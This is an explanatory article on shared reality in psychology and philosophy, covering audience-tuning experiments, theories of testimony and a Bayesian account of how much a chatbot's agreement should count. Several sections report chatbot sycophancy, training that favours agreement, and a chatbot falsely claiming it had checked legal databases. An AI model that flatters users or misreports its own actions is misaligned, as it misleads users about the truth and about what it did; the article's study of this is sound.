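# AI systems as participants in how humans build shared reality

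## What is shared reality, and how did chatbots come to take part in it?

In social psychology, shared reality is the experience of having the same belief, feeling, judgment or other inner state as someone else about something in the world. People look for it all the time, mostly without noticing. For example, someone in a kitchen hears a low hum and asks a friend, "Do you hear that too?" The friend says yes, it's probably the fridge, and the first person is now sure that the hum is real.

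A second person, alone in another kitchen, hears a similar hum. She types a description of it into a chatbot, a product that converses in ordinary language, and asks whether she is imagining things. Unless she sends a recording, the chatbot has only her description to work from, but it replies that compressors often make that sound and that she is probably not imagining it. She feels surer too. Psychologists, philosophers and economists have only begun to study how closely her exchange resembles the one between the friends, and what follows when a great many people have exchanges like hers.

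### What makes a reality shared

The idea that people rely on one another to decide what is real is old, but Hardin and Higgins (1996) gave it an unusually strong form in *Shared Reality*. They argued that an experience nobody else recognises stays fleeting, and that it comes to feel like a fact about the world only once other people verify it. One of the two psychologists had watched his young daughter and her friend refuse to go on playing until they had settled whether a toy animal was a porcupine or a skunk. One of the children begged, "Agree with me, please!", and they hardly used evidence to settle the question.

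Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine (2009), in an article also titled *Shared Reality*, turned the idea into a definition with four conditions. The first is that people must have inner states in common, not just behaviour. A boy who copies his sister's every nod while she listens to her favourite song matches her behaviour, but she feels mocked, not understood. The second is that the inner states must be about the same thing. If a man grieves because his wife has left him, and his friend grieves because the man is in pain, both feel sorrow, but about different things.

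The definition also requires a certain kind of motive. Echterhoff and colleagues identify two, the epistemic wish to understand what is true and the relational wish to feel connected to other people. An employee who adopts the boss's opinion in the hope of a raise states the same view but has no shared reality with the boss under this definition. Finally, the person must experience the connection as successful. Two colleagues who both dislike a newcomer but never find out that they agree hold the same opinion without having a shared reality.

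These conditions exclude some states that resemble shared reality, such as merely knowing what another person thinks. A woman may know that Thomas thinks the new colleague is nice without having a view of the colleague herself. If she comes to share a reality with Thomas, she regards it as a fact that the colleague is nice. In a later review, also titled *Shared Reality*, Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff (2021) describe a broader version of this experience called generalized shared reality, the sense of seeing the world in general the same way as a particular partner. Close partners who have it may feel that they often think of the same thing at the same moment.

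"Reality" here means what feels real. The definition doesn't require the belief to be true, and Echterhoff and colleagues think people want a sense of knowing so strongly that they sometimes prefer less accurate knowledge if it feels more solid. People who share a reality can therefore be wrong about the world, as two friends may be when they agree that the hum is a burglar's drill. A person can also be wrong about what the partner believes. Echterhoff and colleagues describe a new member of a research lab who finds the older members arrogant. He sees another newcomer sitting tensely through a meeting and concludes that she thinks so too, but she is nervous because she idolises them. Until he learns this, he has a shared reality with her, even though she doesn't hold the belief he thinks they share.

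That last point matters for chatbots, although the 2009 article is about people. If the partner need not actually have the matching inner state, then whether a user can have a shared reality with a chatbot depends on what the user takes the chatbot to be, not on whether it believes or feels anything. Someone who reads its replies the way she reads a thermometer may become better informed, but she does not experience a connection to another's inner state, which is a condition of shared reality.

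Experiments on how people use one another's agreement are much better evidence of how badly people need shared reality than anecdotes about isolation are. Echterhoff and colleagues, for example, mention Richard Byrd, who set out to spend six months alone at an Antarctic weather station, to illustrate that total isolation can bring on depression and hallucinations. But fumes from Byrd's stove were poisoning him at the time, which makes his case weak evidence.

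### Supplying information and confirming it

In *An Approach to the Study of Communicative Acts*, Newcomb (1953) drew the basic situation as a triangle connecting two people, A and B, and the thing they communicate about, X. Each person has beliefs and attitudes about X and is more or less attracted to the other person. In the first kitchen, A is the listener, B is the friend and X is the hum.

B can help A in two ways. She can tell A something A doesn't know ("the landlord is running a pump in the basement tonight"), or she can confirm or correct what A already believes ("yes, I hear it", "no, there's nothing"). Her confirmation is useful only if she would have answered differently had A been wrong. A friend who says yes to everything may still be an excellent source on the landlord's pump, but her yes about the hum gives A no evidence that the hum is real.

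Social validation is the process of becoming surer of a belief because someone else appears to hold it. According to the psychology magazine In-Mind, people seek it because they dislike uncertainty. Masi and colleagues (2026) write that agreement from a partner usually raises confidence and trust, while disagreement tends to bring doubt and discomfort. Psychologists call this kind of trust epistemic trust, a willingness to treat another's judgment as a guide to what is true.

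According to ScienceBlog, the philosopher Osler argues that a notebook stores thoughts without answering them and a search engine retrieves information without endorsing anyone's outlook, while a chatbot is both a tool and an apparent conversation partner. This contrast is slightly overstated, because anyone can type a conclusion into a search engine and click on a page that backs it. But the searcher has to find that page and recognise that it was written for strangers, whereas a chatbot's reply addresses her own situation, such as a hum in her kitchen. *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks* (Teixeira, Shergill and Laban, 2026) similarly distinguishes language models from earlier digital media on the grounds that exchanges with them adapt to the user and feel reciprocal.

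Chatbots differ most from reference works where no reference work could help. In *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), Osler observes that people who recount a quarrel with a colleague often want backing for their interpretation of what happened and what it meant, as well as for the facts. That backing has to come from someone who has heard the story, and people can now tell it to a chatbot.

### When agreement should count

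Psychology can explain why agreement feels convincing, but whether it should convince is a question for social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people gain knowledge from and with one another. Its topics include whom to believe when experts differ, what to do when an equally informed person disagrees, and how the make-up of a group helps or hinders its inquiries. Much of the field concerns testimony, or what people tell us, as a source of knowledge. Hardin and Higgins point out that educated people are quite sure the French Revolution took place, though nobody now alive saw it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a trade-off behind such trust. People need so much information from others that they would miss too many truths if they refused every risk of error. Philosophers also care about the independence of sources,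 the degree to which two sources would not make the same error for the same reason. The friend in the kitchen can listen for herself, while a chatbot that works from a typed description depends on what the person asking heard.

### How a chatbot produces a reply, and why it tends to agree

Every chatbot of this kind is built on a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability to each word or word fragment that could come next. Developers adjust the function's internal numbers until it predicts an enormous body of writing well. To produce a reply, the software picks a likely next fragment, adds it to the text, and runs the function again, repeating this until the reply is complete. That text includes everything the user has typed, so her version of events, her tone and any hint of the answer she hopes for all enter the calculation of every word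 of the reply. Many chatbots now also search the web or work through a problem at length before replying, which gives them more information to use than the user's account alone.

A model trained only to predict text is poor at conversation, so developers train it further. In one widespread method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters choose which of two replies to the same message they prefer. Developers use those choices to fit a second model that scores replies, and then adjust the language model towards replies that score well. In the usual formula, the chance that a rater prefers reply 1 to reply 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the scores. Suppose that, among pairs of equally accurate replies, raters choose the one that agrees with the user 55 times in 100. The reply that agrees would then score about 0.2 higher. The difference is small, but training would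 favour agreement in every conversation, including those in which the user is wrong, even if nobody intended it. Raters also reward accuracy, and developers can train against the bias once they look for it.

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or support the user whether or not this is warranted. Agreeing with a claim that the evidence supports is not sycophantic. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) measured how strong the tendency is in an ordinary model. Their 1,500 participants worked through decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as how to invest or how much money to give away. Participants stated which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the choice with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that favoured the user's leaning than one that opposed it, and it gave 63 percent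 more supporting arguments than opposing ones overall. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent standard opening messages from the same tasks to 102 other models from 17 companies. They found a similar average level of sycophancy and no sign that it was rising over time.

That is a large slant, but a little under four in ten of the arguments still went against the user. This fits poorly with an article in Asia Times that contrasts a sister who might dispute a family story with a chatbot that accepts all of it. Both may be right about their own cases, because a model can use facts about an investment problem but gets only one side of a family story. Experiments on how the slant affects people's beliefs and choices have produced more mixed results than many people expect.

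Customers don't always want more agreement, either. According to the same Asia Times article, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, designed its August 2025 model, GPT-5, to be less sycophantic, but soon made it warmer after users said it felt "cold". Yet when Conlon and Schwardmann instructed a model to be more sycophantic, participants rated it less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version. This may be partly because warmth and agreement are different things. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of validation users like best.

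### How many people ask, and what they ask about

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It had 500 million weekly users at the end of March 2025 and about 700 million in early August, according to OpenAI's Nick Turley, quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). CTV News reported 900 million by late February 2026, and later that year reported OpenAI's announcement that it had passed one billion active users. OpenAI wrote in a post about advertising, *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, that ChatGPT alone has more than one billion weekly users. Several competitors report hundreds of millions of users.

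These counts come from the companies themselves and don't distinguish a person who wants one recipe a week from one who talks over her marriage every night. Conlon and Schwardmann list life advice, money, job searches, work tasks, medical guidance and legal matters among the things people ask about. People type political questions into the same text box. The categories also overlap. A worker who wants help with a tense email may add what she thinks of the colleague who provoked it, and the reply may then confirm her view of him as well as supply the help she asked for.

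Companion products such as Replika, marketed for friendship or romance, are therefore not the only chatbots that take part in shared reality. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* covers them alongside general-purpose chatbots and specialised ones such as tutors and therapy bots, and traces the risks of all three kinds to the same underlying models and to design features such as sycophancy.

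### Collective epistemic health

Effects on individual users do not simply add up to effects on a community. Collective epistemic health here means a community's ability to gather independent evidence, place trust where it is earned, and notice and correct its errors.

Suppose a whole street hears the hum. In one version, several residents go out at night and listen from different spots. They give extra weight to a retired electrician who has been right before, and they drop their theory about the transformer when the hum continues through a power cut. In another version, everyone asks the same chatbot, gets much the same explanation, and counts the neighbours' agreement as further proof. The residents end up agreeing in both versions, so agreement is not a good measure of how well the street forms its beliefs. Average accuracy is not quite the right measure either, because the chatbot's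 explanation may well beat most of the neighbours' guesses, and the street could be right more often than before while losing its means of finding out when it is wrong. A chatbot could also help the street check its beliefs, by bringing in evidence that nobody there had or by sending somebody outside to listen.

There is little evidence about how chatbots affect whole populations. In 2026, the Virginia Division of Legislative Services found little scientific support for causal claims at that level, even about the emotional and relational risks that have drawn most of the public attention.

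## How do people use one another to check what they believe?

Psychologists studied how people rely on one another's judgment long before chatbots existed, and their experiments are the baseline for working out what chatbots change. In one of the earliest, in the 1930s, Muzafer Sherif showed participants a point of light in a completely dark room and asked them to judge how far it moved. The light was fixed, but a fixed light in total darkness seems to wander, an illusion known as the autokinetic effect. Participants therefore had only their own impressions and one another's answers to go on.

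Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005), in *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, report that when Sherif's participants judged the light together, their estimates quickly converged, but on a different figure in each group. Everyone saw the same light, so the differences between groups must have come from the people in them. Participants kept to their group's figure when they later judged the light in private, and groups often kept it when new participants replaced old ones.

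Textbooks often pair Sherif's study with Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, but their findings differ. Asch asked participants to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth, a question people almost never got wrong on their own. Each participant answered after several others who, on Asch's instructions, all named the same wrong line. Participants went along with the group on roughly a third of such trials, though about a quarter of them never did. Far fewer gave in when they could write their answers privately, and some who had given in told Asch afterwards that they had known the group was wrong. Much of what he found was therefore public compliance, which is not shared reality because it doesn't require belief, whereas Sherif's participants seem to have believed their answers. Franzen and Mader repeated the line experiment in 2023 with 210 participants and again found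 errors on about a third of trials, and on about a quarter when they paid people for correct answers.

In 1950 Leon Festinger argued that an opinion feels valid to a person to the extent that a group of people with similar opinions holds it too. Only the people she compares herself with need to agree. A 1967 experiment by Pollis, which Echterhoff and colleagues also describe, used sounds in place of Sherif's light, and its results fit this theory well. Participants who had settled on an estimate with a member of their own group stuck to it more firmly than those who had settled on one with a stranger, and they were also much better at converting the others later.

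Festinger's rule has an important exception. People who are still forming a view tend to turn to others like themselves, but according to Echterhoff and colleagues, people who want to verify a view they already hold tend to prefer someone different. This preference is sensible because someone with a different background is less likely to have made the same mistake. On matters of opinion, many people seem to compromise by looking for someone who resembles them in the basics but knows more about the subject.

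### The saying-is-believing effect

In 1978 Higgins and Rholes devised a procedure in which people end up influencing themselves by describing someone to a listener whose opinion of that person they already know. It is now the standard way to study shared reality in the laboratory.

The participant first reads a short essay about a man, often called Michael, whose behaviour can be read kindly or unkindly. In one passage, which Higgins and colleagues reproduce, Michael finishes what he has decided to do, however long it takes, and rarely changes course even when he probably should, so he could be seen as persistent or stubborn. The experimenter mentions in passing that the listener, whom psychologists call the audience, knows Michael and either likes him or doesn't. The participant then describes Michael in writing, without naming him, and the audience is supposed to use the description to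 pick him out of a group. After a break, the participant tries to write down the original essay as exactly as possible.

Participants who read an essay about a man named Michael describe him more warmly when they think their audience likes him. They later remember Michael as they described him, which is called the saying-is-believing effect. Someone who called him stubborn, for example, remembers the essay as describing a more stubborn man than it did. This is an error of memory, because the experimenter asks for the essay's original wording, not for her opinion. In the first studies, the effect appeared even when participants waited two weeks before first trying to recall the essay.

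Higgins and Rholes originally attributed this to memory alone. People recall their own recent words more easily than someone else's earlier ones, so they might remember their description instead of the essay. Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll ran three experiments at the University of Cologne to test whether that explanation is enough.

In the first experiment, 65 students described Michael to a fictitious student named Armin, who supposedly had to find him among 30 people. Ten minutes after they finished writing, the experimenter told some of them that Armin had identified Michael and the rest that he had not. Both groups had already slanted their descriptions by about the same amount. If memory alone were responsible, both should have shown the bias, but only the students who heard that Armin had succeeded did.

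The 66 students in the second experiment received no feedback, and nearly all of them assumed that Armin had found the right man. This time Armin was either a fellow student or a trainee from a nearby hairdressing school, a group the students felt less similar to. They adapted their descriptions to Armin's attitude in both cases, but their memories reliably followed it only when he was a fellow student. The third experiment combined the two variations with 127 participants. The table shows the average tone of what participants recalled, on a scale from −5 (extremely negative) to +5 (extremely positive).

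| Experiment | Audience | Did the audience identify Michael? | Recall if the audience liked him | Recall if the audience disliked him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Student volunteer | Yes | 0.84 | −0.63 |
| 1 | Student volunteer | No | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Fellow student | No feedback | 0.91 | −0.82 |
| 2 | Trainee hairdresser | No feedback | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| 3 | Fellow student | Yes | 1.22 | −0.72 |
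| 3 | Fellow student | No | −0.13 | −0.24 |
| 3 | Trainee hairdresser | Yes | 0.28 | −0.57 |
| 3 | Trainee hairdresser | No | −0.13 | −0.16 |

Psychologists measure such gaps with an effect size, d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. It was 1.23 in the first experiment (after success), 1.21 in the second (with the fellow student) and 1.40 in the third (with both). These are very large effects. At d = 1.2, if we picked one participant at random from each group, the one whose audience liked Michael would remember him more warmly about 80% of the time. But each average in the table comes from only about 16 people, and effects detected in samples that small tend to be overestimated.

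The evidence for a difference between the student and the hairdresser is also weaker than the evidence for a difference between success and failure. In the third experiment, students who heard that the hairdresser had identified Michael showed some bias (d = 0.62), but it fell just short of statistical significance, and the data did not reliably show that the audience's group changed the size of the effect. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that an outsider who visibly identifies the right man may overcome the students' initial doubts.

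To measure epistemic trust, the experimenters also asked participants in the last two experiments, just before the recall task, whether one could trust Armin's judgment of other people. Trust dropped when Armin failed to identify Michael, and participants who trusted him more showed more bias. In the third experiment, the tones of the description and the memory correlated at 0.44 among participants with high trust and at 0.01 among those with low trust. Because the experimenters measured trust rather than assigning it, these figures can't establish that it caused the bias, but they fit that explanation better than one based on mood, which the experiments also tested.

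What the students did was somewhat reasonable. Armin supposedly knew Michael, so if he recognised him from a description, the description was probably accurate in some way. But his success showed only that it was good enough to pick one man out of 30, not that "stubborn" was fairer than "persistent", and it had no bearing on the wording of the essay.

People's reasons for adapting a description matter too. In a 2008 study that Higgins and colleagues review, some participants were told they would be paid to tailor their description to the audience, and others were told to exaggerate for their own amusement. Both groups slanted their descriptions even more than participants given the usual task, yet neither showed the bias in memory. People can apparently slant a description without coming to believe it, provided they know why they are doing so.

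None of this tests what happens when someone already has an opinion. As Echterhoff and colleagues point out, their participants had formed no view of Michael when they learned what the audience thought, so the procedure shows how people form a view with another person's help, not how they confirm one. They expect the two to differ, partly because people may welcome disagreement less once they have worked to reach a conclusion. A woman who asks a friend whether she was right to be angry with her sister has usually already formed a view.

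### Status, expertise and more than one audience

*Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* describes an experiment on the role of status, in which students wrote about an employee for either a student temp or a member of the company's board. They adapted their descriptions to both, but only the temp's attitude influenced their memories of the employee. Although the temp had no special expertise in judging staff, the students trusted the temp more, both as a judge and as someone to connect with, and this trust statistically accounted for the difference in memory.

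Expertise can still matter. Experiments from 2017, also in the review by Higgins and colleagues, began with German students who adapted their descriptions of a person to a Turkish audience, but whose memories did not shift to match. The memory bias grew when the person described was also Turkish, so that the audience could plausibly judge him better. It also grew when three audience members shared the same attitude rather than one holding it alone, and when participants actually produced their message. With all three conditions in place, the bias was as large as it was with a German audience. In *Epistemic authority in communication effects on memory*, Knausenberger, Wagner and colleagues tested expertise directly by having participants describe someone to either a layperson or a personnel psychologist.

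In *Creating shared reality in interpersonal and intergroup communication*, Echterhoff and Higgins propose a model in which a person draws on several inputs, including her audience's judgment and her own message, and each has more influence the more confident she is that it is valid. If she is describing an employee to a board member, his rank may count for little if she doubts that he knows what the employee is like, or suspects that she is only being polite to him.

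In everyday life, people often describe the same person both to his friends and to his enemies. Pinelli, Davachi and Higgins (2022), in *Shared Reality Effects of Tuning Messages to Multiple Audiences*, had 151 Columbia University students write about a man named James for one audience that liked him and another that disliked him. The students adapted each message to its audience, then heard that one audience had identified James and the other had not. Their memories of James leaned towards the view of the audience that had identified him, whichever message they had written first. The average tone of recall was 0.66 when the friendly audience succeeded and −0.01 when the hostile one did. I calculate an effect size (d) of a little over 0.4, about a third of the effect in the Cologne experiments.

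The result depended on which audience had succeeded, not on how warmly or coldly the student had written to it, although the name "saying-is-believing" suggests that tone should matter. Pinelli and colleagues also found no effect a week later among the 109 students who completed a second recall task, whereas the original studies had found one after two weeks. The Columbia students had written two opposing messages and had already recalled the essay once, which could explain the difference, but the finding is still a reason not to assume that a bias of this kind lasts.

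Researchers have reproduced the basic effect many times, in several countries. *The Influence of Communication Modality on the “Saying-Is-Believing” Effect* (2025), from a group at Tianjin Normal University in China, reports it both online and face to face. A negative audience had more influence online, and a positive one had more influence in person. The article also criticizes the wider literature because the vast majority of experiments involve a written message to an audience that doesn't exist. Pinelli and colleagues had to exclude 36 people, almost a fifth of those they tested, who were suspicious of the set-up or did not believe in the two audiences.

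### Seeing the world the same way

Real conversations go back and forth and rarely stay on one subject. To study them, Rossignac-Milon, Bolger and colleagues (*Merged Minds*, 2021) developed a scale that measures how much generalized shared reality people feel with a partner. People rate eight statements from 1 to 7, among them "We frequently think of things at the exact same time" and "Through our discussions, we often develop a joint perspective." The statements name no topic, so one couple can answer with politics in mind and another with food.

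People in relationships of at least a year scored around 5 on average. In one sample, the researchers also asked whether respondents had ever felt that they and their partner had merged their minds. Eighty-two said yes, 84 said no, and 20 had no idea what the question meant. Among those who answered yes or no, the estimated chance of a yes was 82 percent for people one standard deviation above the average on the scale and 14 percent for those one standard deviation below.

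Rossignac-Milon and colleagues paired strangers online to discuss two ambiguous pictures for 12 minutes, and analysed the answers of 232 of them. Those who felt more generalized shared reality with their partner, a sense of being on the same wavelength, were surer that they knew what was going on in the pictures. Each standard deviation of shared reality went with 0.43 standard deviations more certainty, or 0.30 after the researchers adjusted for how far the partners thought they agreed about the pictures. So the feeling seems to go with confidence even among people who perceive the same amount of agreement.

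The link between feeling a shared reality and being certain is a correlation between answers that people gave in the same sitting. Feeling in tune with a partner may make someone surer, but someone who is already sure of her interpretation may also find the conversation smoother. Independent observers rated how often each pair voiced agreement, said the same thing at once or finished each other's ideas. These behaviours predicted the feeling of shared reality, but their overall link to certainty was weak and not statistically significant. The pictures had no correct interpretation, so the study can't be used to judge whether the surer participants' confidence was justified.

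A further experiment showed that couples will work to protect the feeling. Rossignac-Milon and colleagues had partners silently rate fabrics, foods and colours, then gave them a made-up figure for how similarly they experienced the world, supposedly calculated by a computer program. Some couples were told that they overlapped by 31.8 percent and others by 82.4 percent, against an average of 57.1. Among couples who had scored high on the scale beforehand, those given the low figure then agreed aloud more often and mentioned more private jokes and shared memories than those given the high one. Couples who had scored low on the scale showed no such difference. The low figure did not make the high-scoring couples more affectionate in general, so they seem to have been repairing their common view of the world in particular.

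Partners can have this general sense of unity and still disagree about a given subject. *The role of target-specific shared reality in interpersonal interactions and protective health behaviours* (Rossignac-Milon, Schmalbach and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces a separate measure of shared reality about one topic, developed using five studies and 973 participants. In the last study, conducted in January 2022 at the height of the Omicron wave of COVID-19, people's vaccination and precautions were more closely tied to the attitudes of close friends and relatives when they felt they shared a reality with them. This is again a correlation, but it concerns a decision with real consequences rather than the character of an imaginary student.

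### Feedback and certainty

People also become sure of things simply because they keep being right, or seem to. Martí, Mollica and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Certainty Is Primarily Determined by Past Performance During Concept Learning*. Participants had to work out a hidden rule, such as "red and not round", that decided whether an object belonged to a made-up category. They guessed, found out whether they were right, and reported how certain they were that they understood the rule. An earlier report of the work, *What determines human certainty?*, describes 552 participants.

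The researchers compared these reports with an idealised learner that gives every possible rule a probability based on all the evidence so far. For this learner, a wrong guess is as informative as a right one, because either way it finds out whether the object belongs to the category. Its certainty should depend on how many plausible rules remain. One way to measure that is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each rule. Two equally likely rules give an entropy of 1 bit. If the probability of one rises to 95 percent, the entropy falls to about 0.3 bits.

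Participants learned at roughly the pace that the ideal model predicts, but their certainty followed how well they had been doing lately. Martí told ZME Science that people could get their first 19 guesses wrong, but "if they got the last five right, they felt very confident". He added that relying on the latest feedback instead of everything one has seen is a poor strategy for finding the truth.

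Relying on recent feedback isn't foolish, though. Someone guessing blindly between yes and no will get five in a row right only once in 32 attempts on average, so a run of successes is evidence of having learned something. But a wrong rule can also produce such a run if the latest objects happen not to expose the mistake. The feedback in this experiment was also always accurate, because it came from a computer programmed with the rule. If people rely as heavily on recent approval from a friend who is guessing too, or who would rather not argue, their confidence could rise with no improvement in what they know, but this experiment did not test that.

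In two experiments, Orticio, Martí and Kidd found that people endorsed a belief more strongly after coming to think it was more common (*Social Prevalence Is Rationally Integrated in Belief Updating*, 2022). The effect was greater among people who were initially unsure, as one would expect if they were combining their own view with other people's and giving more weight to whichever seemed more reliable.

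Suppose a woman rates the truth of a claim at 40 out of 100, and what she hears from others points to 80. She should move to 60 if she considers both sources equally reliable, but only to (3 × 40 + 80)/4 = 50 if she considers her own information three times as reliable. Orticio and colleagues call this weighting rational, and it is a rational way to combine evidence. But it depends on her knowing roughly how many people hold the belief, and they warn that counts of likes and shares on social media can make a false claim look more popular, and therefore more believable, than it is.

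## When does agreement give a reason to believe, and does a chatbot's agreement qualify?

It makes sense to give more weight to reliable sources, but people often can't tell which sources are reliable. A traveller who asks a stranger for directions to her hotel knows nothing about him, yet most of us would think it reasonable for her to follow them. Philosophers who study testimony disagree about why this is reasonable.

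### Two views of testimony

Reductionists, whose view goes back at least to David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker is reliable, and that these reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. Global reductionists require evidence that people generally tell the truth, while local reductionists require evidence that this speaker is reliable on this occasion.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the main objections. To establish that testimony is generally reliable, a hearer would have to check more history, medicine and biology than anyone has time for, and she would soon be relying on one person's testimony to confirm another's. The local version avoids this problem, but it seems to imply that three-year-olds have no justification for believing their parents, and that the traveller has none for believing the stranger.

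Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer may believe what she is told unless she has a reason to doubt it. Reid thought that people are naturally inclined to tell the truth and to believe one another, so that trusting testimony is as basic as trusting one's eyes. Critics reply that this permits gullibility. In one of their examples, aliens drop a notebook that seems to say, in English, that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the story, but it would be odd to believe it when she can't tell whether the notebook is a diary or a novel.

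Hybrid views set requirements for both the speaker and the hearer. In one of them, the speaker must be reliable, while the hearer needs only enough evidence to make relying on the speaker not irrational.

Reid based default trust on a fact about human nature, so his reason does not cover a chatbot any more than it covers the notebook. Developers train chatbots partly on what raters prefer, which is different from giving them a disposition to tell the truth. Even if a non-reductionist extends default trust to chatbots, a user who knows that they tend to agree with people has a reason to doubt a reply that agrees with her. She has much less reason to doubt a reply about a subject on which she has expressed no view. Both theories therefore require some independent support for a chatbot's agreement, even if they differ about its other statements.

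### Can users find that support?

Magnus's *On trusting chatbots* considers five common ways people judge claims they read online and argues that chatbots undermine all of them.

One way to judge a claim is to ask whether its source has authority. Magnus argues that a chatbot can't have any, since it models how people write and has no separate model of the world they write about. He mentions two lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked whether the cases were real, and the chatbot replied that it had checked legal databases, which it had no means of doing. Another way is to look at the style. Someone who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics, but a language model can produce the style without the knowledge.

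Readers also ask whether a claim is plausible. According to Magnus, this still works for rejecting absurd replies, but it gives little reason to accept sensible-sounding ones, because a chatbot may word a guess exactly as it words a fact. A more careful reader might test the source on something she already knows, which Magnus calls calibration. This works with a human expert because it would be a strange coincidence if his knowledge ended just where hers did. But ChatGPT gave Magnus fairly good answers about a well-known argument in the philosophy of science and terrible ones about the closely related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, which only a few papers mention by name. It credited the thesis to James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis.

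The last method is to consult several sources. Magnus thinks asking several chatbots is little better than asking one, and researchers have since tested this claim.

Magnus's examples come from 2023, and his argument about authority is the most outdated. When a chatbot searches the web and links to a page, the user can judge that page as they would any other. A source can also be reliable without caring about truth, as a thermometer is, and Magnus himself believes a shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock. His point about calibration is harder to answer, because a chatbot's accuracy can still vary with the topic and the wording of the question in ways a user can't predict. He claims only that anyone who trusts chatbots should be able to explain why, not that he has proved nobody should trust them.

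Schneider (2024), in the draft paper *Chatbot Epistemology*, reaches a stronger conclusion using two theories of justification. Reliabilists say that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't understand the process. Schneider argues that chatbots fail this test because they invent facts, reproduce biases and flatter users. Internalists say that the believer must have access to her justification. Schneider takes this to mean that a chatbot user, or an expert she trusts, must know how the system generated the reply, what data the reply was based on, that nobody had tampered with the system, and how to trace a mistake. Ordinary users don't know these things, and experts often don't either.

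The first half of this argument is too hasty, since a list of defects doesn't show how often a model is wrong. The same model could be reliable about capital cities but not about who started a quarrel. The second half sets a demanding standard. Most patients can't explain how a blood test works, and their doctors may rely more on its record of accuracy than on its chemistry. Researchers can also measure a chatbot's accuracy without knowing how it arrived at each reply.

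Schneider also describes a "challenge of diachronic justification", which is that evidence about one version of a model may not apply to the next. I think this is her best point. A company can update a chatbot without its users noticing, whereas a doctor rarely changes so suddenly. Testing every version and telling users the results would help.

### Does a chatbot testify at all?

On most accounts, to testify is to intend to communicate something, and most philosophers doubt that chatbots have intentions. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, describes the more radical worry that their output doesn't mean anything. Some theories of meaning require a speaker's intentions, while others require the right causal connections to the things words refer to, or the ability to follow a convention when one could do otherwise. Current chatbots seem to meet none of these requirements.

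Yet someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets the answer "Ouagadougou" has learned something. Mallory explains this by treating the output as literally meaningless but meaningful within a game of make-believe. People can learn where an Italian town is by imagining Italy as a boot, without believing it is one. Similarly, a user can learn from a chatbot by treating it as a speaker, without being deluded about what it is. Other philosophers, including Cappelen and Dever, would rather extend theories of meaning to cover machines.

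Either approach can explain how a reply could inform someone, but not whether she should believe it, and Mallory deliberately keeps the two questions separate. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, is more helpful on the second question. Philosophers have coined terms such as "AI-testimony" or redefined epistemic authority to include machines, but Bell doubts that this new vocabulary answers much. He proposes reasoning about an AI system as if it were a human testifier, much as scientists reason by analogy, while keeping track of where the analogy fails.

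The method depends on choosing the right human. A user will draw a different conclusion from a chatbot's agreement if she imagines a frank friend who has looked into the matter than if she imagines an employee who rarely contradicts the boss. We can use probability theory to calculate how different those conclusions should be.

### How much one agreement is worth

Let H be the claim that a person's belief is true, and A the event that a source agrees with her. By Bayes' rule,

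P(H | A) = P(A | H) P(H) / P(A).

The same rule gives the probability that she is wrong, P(not H | A). Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(A) and leaves

P(H | A) / P(not H | A) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(A | H) / P(A | not H)].

When a source agrees with someone, her new odds of being right are her old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how often the source agrees with her when she is right divided by how often it agrees when she is wrong. If the source agrees equally often in both cases, the ratio is 1 and its agreement should not change her belief.

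Suppose a woman is 60% sure that the hum in her kitchen comes from the fridge, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Her friend listens independently and is right 80% of the time, so the friend will agree with her 80% of the time if she is right and 20% of the time if she is wrong. If the friend agrees, her odds are multiplied by 4 (80% divided by 20%) to become 6 to 1, and she should now be 86% sure.

A chatbot that has only her description might agree with her 90% of the time when she is right and 80% of the time when she is wrong. The ratio is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, so its agreement should raise her confidence only from 60% to 63%. Its disagreement is rarer and more informative, because it is twice as likely when she is wrong (20%) as when she is right (10%). That ratio is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, so its disagreement should lower her confidence from 60% to 43%.

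The table shows what would happen to 100 people in her position, of whom 60 are right.

| Source | Agrees, person right | Agrees, person wrong | Disagrees, person right | Disagrees, person wrong | Belief after agreement | Belief after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 48 | 8 | 12 | 32 | 86% | 27% |
| Chatbot | 54 | 32 | 6 | 8 | 63% | 43% |

The chatbot agrees with 86 of the 100, and 32 of those 86 are wrong. Someone who knows how readily it agrees will barely change their mind, so its agreement will do them little harm. The mistake is to treat its agreement like the friend's and become 86% sure when only 63% is warranted. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to repeated exchanges, where a user who takes each sycophantic example as independent evidence grows steadily surer without getting closer to the truth.

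These agreement rates are invented, but recent experiments suggest that real models cover a similar range. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave models multiple-choice exam questions along with a user's answer that differed from the one the model would otherwise have chosen. Half of the users' answers were right. Claude Opus 5 switched to the user's answer 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time.

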